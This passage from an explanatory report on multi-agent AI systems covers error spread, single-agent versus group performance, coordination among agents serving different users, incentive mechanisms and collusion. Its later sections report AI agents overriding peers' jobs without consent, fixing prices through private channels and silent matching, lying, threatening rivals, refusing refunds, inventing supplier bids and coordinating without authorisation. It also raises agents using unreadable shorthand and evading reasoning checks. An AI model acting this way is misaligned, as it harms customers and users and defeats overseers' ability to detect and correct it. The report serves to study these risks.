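While few agents hold the statement, the model predicts that it will spread if βρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ(A), measures how strongly the links can sustain growth over repeated rounds. It is 2 for the hub and 4 for the fully linked group, so both are far above the threshold. In a one-way chain, nothing returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is 0 and the model predicts that the statement will die out. However, the statement reached 92% of the agents in the chain. In a short project, a mistake can do damage in a single pass from the first agent to the last.

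Xie and colleagues then planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used programs for running groups of agents. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on it, even in groups that included a reviewer. In the two programs built around a hub, the notice reached all the agents if the hub received it first, but only 15.9% of them in one program and 9.7% in the other if a worker did.

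A controller can therefore contain a worker's mistake, but it spreads its own mistakes to every agent. That containment may help explain why orchestrated groups had the lowest trace-based amplification in Kim and colleagues' experiments. However, Xie and colleagues put the notice into an agent's standing instructions, which probably made it harder to reject than an ordinary mistake. Stand-alone agents can't pass mistakes to one another, but copies of one model can still make the same mistake separately.

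### Whether a single agent would do as well

Comparing the structures with each other doesn't show whether a group was necessary. A group usually makes many more model calls than a single agent, and a single agent given the same resources might do as well.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine published studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a group beat a single answer from one model, and the study had also tested a vote among several answers from that model. Against the vote, the group's advantage disappeared or reversed in 53 of them. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The gain came from having five attempts, and the discussion reduced it.

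Messages can add information only if agents know different things. Suppose three agents each see one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Two agents who pool what they saw still know nothing about the answer, but all three can work it out together. If every agent sees all three coins, they learn nothing new about the coins by talking, although they may still find mistakes in their reasoning. Agents may also fail to use the different information they have, as in the earlier example of the two job candidates. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between agents running an open-weight model, their debates still scored below chance.

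Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a more general argument:

1. In a group, an agent's message is based on the context it has read.
2. A single agent with the whole context could write the same message and then treat it exactly as the receiving agent would.
3. The best possible single agent therefore does at least as well as the group.

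The argument is valid, but a real model may fall far short of the best possible one. Tran and Kiela accept this and predict that groups become competitive with a single agent when that agent uses its context badly, as can happen when the context is long.

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several connected facts, giving single agents and groups the same limits on thinking tokens. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every limit except the lowest. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for debating agents. With 100 tokens, debating agents led by 37.0% to 29.0%, although Tran and Kiela note that this limit leaves almost no room for reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent's lead in accuracy was tiny, so its main advantage was simplicity.

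Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, had one agent play every role in a group, one after another, in a single conversation. They prove that this produces the same results as separate agents if the agents all run the same model and read the same shared history, tools always return the same output for the same input, and the model's random choices match. Under these conditions, the model receives the same text at every step either way.

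In tests with GPT-4o mini, the single agent roughly matched the groups. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 91.1% and the group it imitated scored 90.1%. On questions that combined several documents, it scored 68.4 against the group's 72.1, but the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. A single conversation is cheaper because the model can reuse its stored calculations for text it has already processed. (The costs are estimates that assume ideal reuse.)

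This is a strong objection to groups that only divide one model into roles. It is weaker for long jobs, where the shared history may not fit in one context, and for work that several agents could do at the same time. The tests also used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and mostly short tasks. Groups that combine different models are another exception in principle, since one model can't fully imitate another. But the one mixed group that Xu and colleagues tested mostly did no better than the best group running a single model.

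*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for groups on command-line tasks, where Kim and colleagues' orchestrated groups had done badly. The work passed along a line of specialist agents, such as a solver and a tester, which could send it back for revision. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy rose as the group grew from one agent to five, then fell at seven. But costs rose roughly in proportion to the group's size, so a single agent with five times the budget might have improved as much.

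### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

Anthropic's comparison, mentioned earlier, between 45 agents with a shared forum and independent agents assigned parts of the code also depends on what each group was free to do. The agents ran Mythos Preview and searched open-source projects for security flaws. Those on the forum had identical instructions, covered 15 projects and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

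| Method | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

Much of the coordinating agents' apparent threefold advantage in efficiency came from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the cost per flaw was similar for both groups. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have found more flaws, but Anthropic didn't test this.

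The agents on the forum also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. This may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the wider search. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The larger group found 266 flaws but missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, so using both methods would find more than using either alone.

### Agents that serve different people

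All of these groups shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues instead studied agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. They compared one coordinator that served every user, a team of peers that each served one user and could exchange messages, and a "silent" team that couldn't exchange messages. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four environments: 25 with a shared computing budget, 24 in a clinic, 25 with personal assistants and 3 with a queue for software changes. In all four environments, coordinators did better than teams that could exchange messages.

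In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers' jobs would use 288 million tokens overnight, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs provide evidence for a product launch review on Monday, while Omar's are routine checks. Rosa's job needs 90 million tokens and could easily wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically, and any agent can cancel any of them. If no agent intervenes, much of the budget goes to jobs that never finish.

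The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best achievable.

| Model | Coordinator | Talking team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Silent agents could see a dashboard of everyone's jobs, but it didn't show how much each job mattered. Talking agents could share that information in messages, which probably explains part of their teams' higher scores.

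As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Teams with low participation also scored lower. The inactivity resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis experiment, since no particular agent was responsible for setting priorities.

Some agents cancelled or shrank a peer's job without asking or warning that peer. Teams running GPT or Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Another model judged whether the peer had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher, perhaps because the takeovers freed budget for more valuable jobs. Takeovers may also be a sign of an active team, in which case some of the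 higher scores would have other causes.

The pattern was milder in the queue for software changes, where four users each wanted a fix merged before a deadline and there wasn't time for all of them. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible value, and the Opus 5 coordinator delivered 92%. Teams merged the more valuable change first in 19–49% of pairs of merged changes, while coordinators did so in 97–100%.

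With the personal assistants, one user in each group made a special request about a shared food order or booking, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as talking teams did, and silent teams rarely honoured it. Messages often reached the deciding agent too late. That agent honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in its context and 19–36% when it wasn't, so late messages explain much of the failure to honour requests, but not all of it. In 65–77% of episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request.

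### Why silent agents sometimes did better

In the clinic, each caller had an agent, and between 17 and 52 agents shared a fully booked calendar. To fit in an urgent patient in time, an agent had to free a routine patient's slot and then find the routine patient another one. In half the scenarios, the caller gave all the facts about the urgency in one call, and in the rest the facts came over two to five calls. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the clinic saw the urgent patient by the deadline and rebooked the routine patient.

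| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: talking team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

Silent teams matched or beat talking teams with four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and talking teams in 69.5%. The exception was GPT-5.6-terra, whose silent team was about three points behind. Some of its agents had stopped replying, and the software then shut them out for the rest of the episode.

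Agents in the silent teams could still share information through the patient notes and the calendar, so one agent could record a symptom and another could act on it. By the definitions used here, they were peers working through a shared record. The notes contained the facts that mattered for each decision, whereas the dashboard in the budget scenarios left out the most important fact.

Messages also couldn't fix the main cause of Opus 5's failures, which was that agents set the wrong priority even when they had enough information. When its teams that could exchange messages missed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, and the agent that last dealt with the patient had them in 57%. Often that agent booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Wrong priorities explain why messages helped little, but not why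 Opus 5 did worse with them. The messages may have distracted the agents or slowed them down, but the experiment didn't test this.

Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5. At least one agent had all the facts at some point in only 47% of the scattered cases that its talking teams missed.

### Remedies and where they failed

Paliskara and colleagues tried different remedies in different environments. For the shared budget, they added a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat a team without a lead at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, but not in groups of sixteen.

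The comparison between leads and coordinators isn't quite fair. The researchers told the leads to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but they told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. The coordinator might have matched the leads if it had been given the same instructions.

Teams didn't need a lead in the queue for software changes. They reached 97% of the best possible value when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead announced which change to drop. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the priorities. Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last change.

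Explicit procedures worked best in the clinic. The researchers told agents never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a visit that day, to act on facts that came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators did not have these instructions.

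A lead barely helped the personal assistants. It can submit an order too early as easily as any other agent can. The researchers reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honour the special request. With no changes, 45.5% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 47.4% when only a lead could submit the order. A lead made no useful difference with Sonnet 5 either.

A software check that blocked the order until the agent submitting it had read all its messages worked much better. Success in the reruns rose to 73.1% with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Adding notes to each item and requiring its owner's acknowledgement raised these rates to 78.9% and 72.0%, though these gains may be due to chance. Even with the check, more than a quarter of the reruns failed, because an agent can read a request and still override it. Written rules against overriding others also helped, but the teams still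 did much worse than the coordinator.

### What the coordinator knew

The coordinator in these experiments had more information than the agents on a team, so the comparison changed what the agents knew as well as who was in charge. In the budget scenario with Nadia and Rosa, the coordinator received one message that described all four researchers' jobs and how much each mattered, while each agent on a team received only its own user's request.

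The results suggest that the gap is partly due to differences in what the agents know. With GPT-5.6-sol, talking teams in the clinic were 36 points behind the coordinator when facts were scattered, but only 4 points behind when each caller gave all the facts at once. In the software queue, Opus 5 teams caught up once every agent knew the priorities. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams were 12 points behind even when the facts arrived together. A direct test would be to give every team agent the coordinator's full message and measure the remaining gap.

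Collecting information is also part of a controller's job, so this advantage is real wherever someone can collect the information. That is harder when the agents have different owners.

Results from groups with a shared goal may not carry over to agents with different users. Xu and colleagues' single agent can play every role because all the roles serve the same goal. If it served both Nadia and Rosa, it would also have to decide whose job to drop. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, peers did about as well as an orchestrated group, and a finding by one agent helped them all. But Nadia doesn't benefit when her agent tells the others that some of her jobs could wait.

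The group score also treats users' interests as if they belonged to one person. A coordinator can score well by cancelling Rosa's job, which she said she wouldn't mind. Omar's jobs are the least important of those due that night, and he offered to drop as many as necessary. Users who expect their requests to come last might exaggerate their urgency or prefer their own agent, even if the group would do better with a coordinator. The users in these scenarios described their needs honestly, so the experiments don't show how a coordinator would handle users who didn't.

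## What restores cooperation, and when cooperation does harm

Neither a team lead nor a check for unread messages removes what a user gains by exaggerating to get ahead in the queue. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment didn't change any agent's incentives either. Difference rewards, tolls, contracts, mediators and reputation do change incentives, but each needs someone able to apply it, and some can also help agents cooperate at everyone else's expense.

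### Difference rewards

Suppose two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. The fast server gives a payoff of 10 to a single user or 5 each to two. The slow server gives 4 to each user. An agent that pursues its own payoff always chooses the fast server, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the other agent is there and 10 instead of 4 if it isn't. Both agents therefore choose it, and their total payoff is 10. If one moved to the slow server, the total would rise to 14, but that agent would lose 1.

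A difference reward pays an agent only for what it adds. If G is the value of the outcome for the whole group, agent i's reward is

Dᵢ = G(with i) − G(without i),

where the other agents make the same choices in both terms.

| Other agent's server | Own server | Own payoff | G with the agent | G without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fast | Slow | 4 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
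| Slow | Fast | 10 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Slow | Slow | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

With these rewards, each agent does best on whichever server the other isn't using, and the total is 14 when they use different servers. The agents still have to decide who uses which. If each independently picks the fast server 60% of the time, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, but the average total is only 11.6.

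Difference rewards work because agent i cannot affect G(without i). Any change in its behaviour therefore changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes the group's value. This means the best outcome for the group is always a Nash equilibrium, though there may be worse equilibria too. They also remove the motive for sabotage that Kanchi created with relative rewards. If the group's value is the sum of two agents' scores, an agent that cuts its peer's score from 100 to 0 reduces its own reward by 100.

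Paying every agent the full team score would align their interests just as well, but it obscures what each one contributed. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) point out in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* that this problem gets worse as a group grows. Suppose each of 100 agents finishes its job half the time, and the team score, G, is the number of finished jobs. One agent's success adds 1 to G, while chance variation in the other 99 agents' results typically changes it by about 5. Subtracting G(without i), the number of jobs the other 99 finished, removes that variation. Tumer and Wolpert say in *A Survey of Collectives* that the full team reward works well for small groups but not for hundreds or thousands of agents.

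Rewarding an agent for what it adds to the group's result is difficult because it requires working out what the group would have achieved without that agent. This is easy for two servers with known payoffs, but much harder for a program written by eight coders, since the other seven might have filled the gap. A language-model agent also responds to such a reward only if its developer trains it on the reward, or if it actually pursues a score described in its prompt.

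### Tolls

A designer can choose what its own agents pursue, but not what other people's agents pursue. Whoever runs the servers can still charge them, and the right charge follows from the difference reward. An agent's contribution to the group is its own payoff minus the harm it does to the others:

Dᵢ = uᵢ − (the others' payoffs without i − the others' payoffs with i).

An agent that pays a toll equal to the harm it does to others is therefore left with its difference reward. The second user of the fast server gets 5 and reduces the first user's payoff by 5, so it should pay a toll of 5. The toll on Pigou's narrow road works the same way.

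The charge doesn't have to be exact. If the fast server costs a flat fee t, using it is worth 5 − t to an agent that shares it and 10 − t to an agent that has it alone, compared with 4 for using the slow server. With any fee between 1 and 6, one agent uses each server. Above 6, both avoid the fast server and the total drops to 8.

A toll can leave the agents worse off even when it improves the total. With a fee of 5, the agent on the fast server keeps 5 and the other gets 4. Together they have 9, less than the 10 they had before, and the operator collects 5. The agents' owners have good reason to object unless the operator returns the money in a way that doesn't depend on which server each agent chose.

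To charge a toll, someone has to control access, measure use and collect payment. The toll will change the agents' behavior only if they count the money as a cost. An agent ordered to finish by noon at any price will pay the toll and carry on as before.

Operators can use quotas when agents don't respond to prices. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend pricing, quotas or rationing for shared resources because these measures let the operator see and govern each agent's use. They argue that voluntary restraint fails because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. An agent can get a second quota by registering under a second name, but a second name doesn't help it avoid a price per request.

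### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Agents can also change their own incentives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms for doing so: repetition (explained in an earlier section), contracts, mediators and reputation.

A contract moves payoffs between agents depending on what they do. If both agents in the test-server game sign a contract under which a lone defector transfers 3 to its partner, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector yields 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting too.

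Contracts can also help where repeated interaction can't. Suppose agent A can do either a job worth 10 to B and nothing to itself, or a different job worth 1 to itself. If B can do nothing for A in return, meeting again doesn't help, but a contract in which B pays A 5 for the first job makes both better off. Contracts only work if someone verifies what each agent did and enforces the payment, and if the agents have something they can transfer. The agents also have to agree to the contract together, since Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fails if each player can only commit to payments on its own.

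A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision, following a plan it publishes in advance. On the test server, the plan could be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting for oneself. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too, but at most 1 by acting for itself, because the mediator then defects for B. If B doesn't delegate but A does, the mediator defects for A, which is A's better move anyway.

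A mediator acts only for the agents that choose to use it, unlike an orchestrator, which assigns work to its agents. The mediator must be able to act in the agents' place, and they must trust it to follow its plan.

Reputation lets agents respond to how a partner treated someone else. If A flooded the queue when it shared a server with C, B can refuse to hold back for A, even if A and B have never met. This requires lasting identities, reliable records and a good chance that A will need a partner again. The records may also need to show why an agent defected. Otherwise, an agent that sees only B's last move may punish B for responding to A's cheating.

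A good record doesn't guarantee good behaviour when the stakes rise. Reid and colleagues describe agents that build up trust and then betray it when they have most to gain. For example, the prospect of losing $50 in future business won't deter an agent from stealing $500.

### What CoopEval found

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can, in principle, solve a social dilemma. If every player would prefer some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a suitable contract or mediator can create an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Repetition or detailed reputation can do the same if the game is likely enough to continue. However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

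Six model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games against one another: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about paying into a common fund, a game about trusting a partner to share its returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which to use.

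In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | not calculated |
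| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Among the mechanisms, contracts had the highest average and reputation the lowest. The order among contracts, mediators and repetition is less certain, because results varied widely between games and each match-up ran only three times.

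The last column qualifies the earlier argument that selection favours agents that seize resources. Selection favoured defectors when no mechanism was in place, but cooperators under repetition, mediators and contracts. Which agents spread depends on the rules they compete under, which people can sometimes change.

Reputation did badly partly because the agents didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Extra detail about earlier partners didn't help and may have made things slightly worse. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models, often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts in the first column.

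Contracts raised average payoffs, but some models gained more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

These results probably overstate how well contracts and mediators would work elsewhere. The games had a few clearly labelled moves, the software enforced every contract, and every mediator acted as it had promised. In a real dispute between two companies' agents, the hardest part may be establishing what happened and collecting the payment.

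### Who can apply these measures

Someone must have the authority to enforce a contract or charge a toll. Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they may write together or take from a platform such as an online marketplace. In open environments, no common authority governs the agents.

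Reid and colleagues discuss pricing, quotas, binding commitments and reputation at these tiers. The table extends their reasoning to difference rewards and mediators.

| Measure | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | Possible for the whole group | Each organisation can set them only for its own agents | Each organisation can set them only for its own agents |
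| Tolls and quotas | The organisation sets them | The operator of the shared system sets them | Only the owner of a particular resource can charge for it |
| Contracts and mediators | Possible, though a direct order is often simpler | The shared rules can provide enforcement | Only for agents that have opted into the same system |
| Reputation | The organisation keeps its own records | A shared identity system supports it | Voluntary, and vulnerable to fake identities |

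Once a second organisation joins, nobody can set every agent's goal or read every agent's logs. A platform can replace some of this power with rules that all members accept, such as a requirement to test their agents together. It can also allow time to cancel a deal and set a procedure for resolving disputes.

Without shared rules, organisations also lose the power to compel anyone outside them. Agents can still adopt common standards voluntarily, but these don't bind agents that stay out. Reputation weakens most, because an agent that has cheated can return under a new name or create several identities that vouch for one another. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but that researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them.

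Tying each identity to a verified person or company would let a reputation system ignore praise from accounts with the same owner. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Until one does, an organisation's main protection is to limit what its own agents can do and how much they can lose in a deal with a stranger.

An organisation can also change tiers without noticing. A company that runs all the agents in its customer service may think of the system as its own. Once a customer sends an agent to claim a refund, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern.

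### Why the tiers aren't coordination structures

The tier determines who can make rules that bind the agents' owners. Agents in the same tier may still divide their work in different ways, so the three tiers don't correspond to central control, peer cooperation and stand-alone action.

All three structures can exist inside one organisation, as the earlier examples from Cursor and Anthropic show. Under shared rules, two companies can use one orchestrator, contributors' agents can work as peers on an open-source program, and rival sellers' agents can set prices without arranging them with each other. Even in an open environment, an agent could hire strangers for parts of a job and direct their work. This would be central control, although the owners would have no common authority over them.

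The tier does affect how easily a group can change its structure. If a company's peer agents keep overwriting each other's files, the company can appoint a controller immediately, but peers from different companies would need an agreement first.

### Sellers that stop competing

Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm others whose interests they disregard. Their scale counts only the players' payoffs, so it can't detect this harm. Sellers that agreed to overcharge their customers would score well on it.

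Anthropic tested whether agents would do this in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. In a single round, a seller can undercut the others slightly and take all their customers, so the price should fall to cost. Each experiment had three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each sought to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they used it to collude. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the niches among the sellers. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

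The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion. Anthropic also describes the silent price matching as collusion, but this is less certain because the company doesn't report how far the prices were above cost.

Repetition explains why self-interested sellers might keep prices high. Suppose n sellers share a profit of π equally each round. A seller that undercuts the rest gets nearly all of π once, and then nothing if the others respond with a permanent price war. If δ is the chance of another round, keeping the price high is at least as good when

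(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. Adding sellers should therefore make collusion harder to sustain, though eight agents that expect to trade for a long time can still collude. The threat of retaliation sustains collusion here, as it sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The public board strengthens that threat because everyone can see a price cut immediately.

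A marketplace could weaken the threat by delaying information about price cuts. If sellers take k rounds to notice a cut, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With three sellers and a delay of five rounds, δ has to be at least 0.92. But the delay may be hard to maintain, because a seller's agent can look up prices as a customer would.

Collusion also happens outside simulations. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. The software didn't use language models and had no explicit channel for communication.

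Banning private messages is therefore not enough to prevent collusion. Reid and colleagues recommend that a marketplace watch for suspicious patterns across all its sellers, such as synchronised price rises, and suspend trading when it finds them. They also recommend checking agents' written reasoning, but a seller that profits from collusion has little reason to look for it, so the marketplace must require the checks. If developers then train agents to avoid triggering the checks, the agents may learn to collude in ways the checks miss.

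### Cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena

In a longer simulation, AI agents both colluded with their rivals and were openly hostile to them. In Vending-Bench Arena, built by Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. According to Anderson, Claude models also lied, threatened rivals and refused refunds. The cartel helped its members at the customers' expense, while the threats were ordinary competition between sellers.

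Anderson says that Anthropic traced the behaviour to two kinds of training, one for business tasks and one for resisting hostile agents. Anderson and the DeepLearning.AI article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* both report that Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. Anderson says the misconduct in the Arena then disappeared.

The change may have had a drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acted as an agent. For example, it was more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that the missing training probably caused the decline. That is plausible,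 but the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the next Opus model, Opus 5, set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring requests for refunds. Yet in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Both results can be right if the audit rarely puts the model in a market with rivals. Anderson points out that the major developers' system cards contain very few multi-agent tests.

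### Does training agents to cooperate invite collusion?

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated with one another without permission. Anderson connects such cases with the way developers now train models to work in groups. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training for teamwork rewards a model for acting on other agents' requests.
2. In use, a request from an unauthorised group can look much like a request from an authorised one.
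3. A model trained in this way will therefore sometimes join groups that nobody approved.

OpenAI believes this training made its agents more deferential, which supports the argument. Anderson adds that agents trained to communicate within tight limits on text may develop shorthand that people can't easily read, making collusion harder to notice.

The weakest step is from acting on authorised requests to acting on unauthorised ones. A developer could include unauthorised requests in training and reward the model for refusing or reporting them. It is unclear whether the model would then refuse or report such requests in unfamiliar situations.

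The pricing evidence, however, shows that agents can collude without any disposition to help one another. Anthropic's sellers pursued their own profit. The models in *CoopEval* defected when they had nothing to gain from cooperating, and mostly gave self-interested reasons when they did cooperate. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude formed cartels after training meant to make it better at business and harder to exploit, and stopped when Anthropic removed that training. Training agents to be less cooperative would therefore not prevent price-fixing, and might encourage it.

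These two positions are compatible because they concern different reasons for colluding. A seller joins a cartel because it expects to profit, while a deferential agent may join an unapproved group because another agent asked it to, even if it gains nothing. Teamwork training could increase the risk of collusion through deference without affecting the risk of collusion for profit. Anderson expects that training agents to resist outside influence would have its own dangers, since an agent that clings to its goal may fight other agents or ignore a person's correction.

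Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though Anderson considers that case less serious. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic, like OpenAI, trains its models to work under an orchestrator. If that training is the main cause of the unauthorized coordination, developers can change it. Anderson would be more worried if models had learned from ordinary training that recruiting other agents is a good way to succeed at difficult tasks.

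A developer could separate these explanations by giving teamwork training to one of two copies of the same model, then sending both copies the same requests from an authorised orchestrator and from an unknown agent. If the training raised compliance only with the orchestrator, it would have taught cooperation without making the model easier to recruit. Running both copies in the pricing game would show whether the training also affected collusion for profit.
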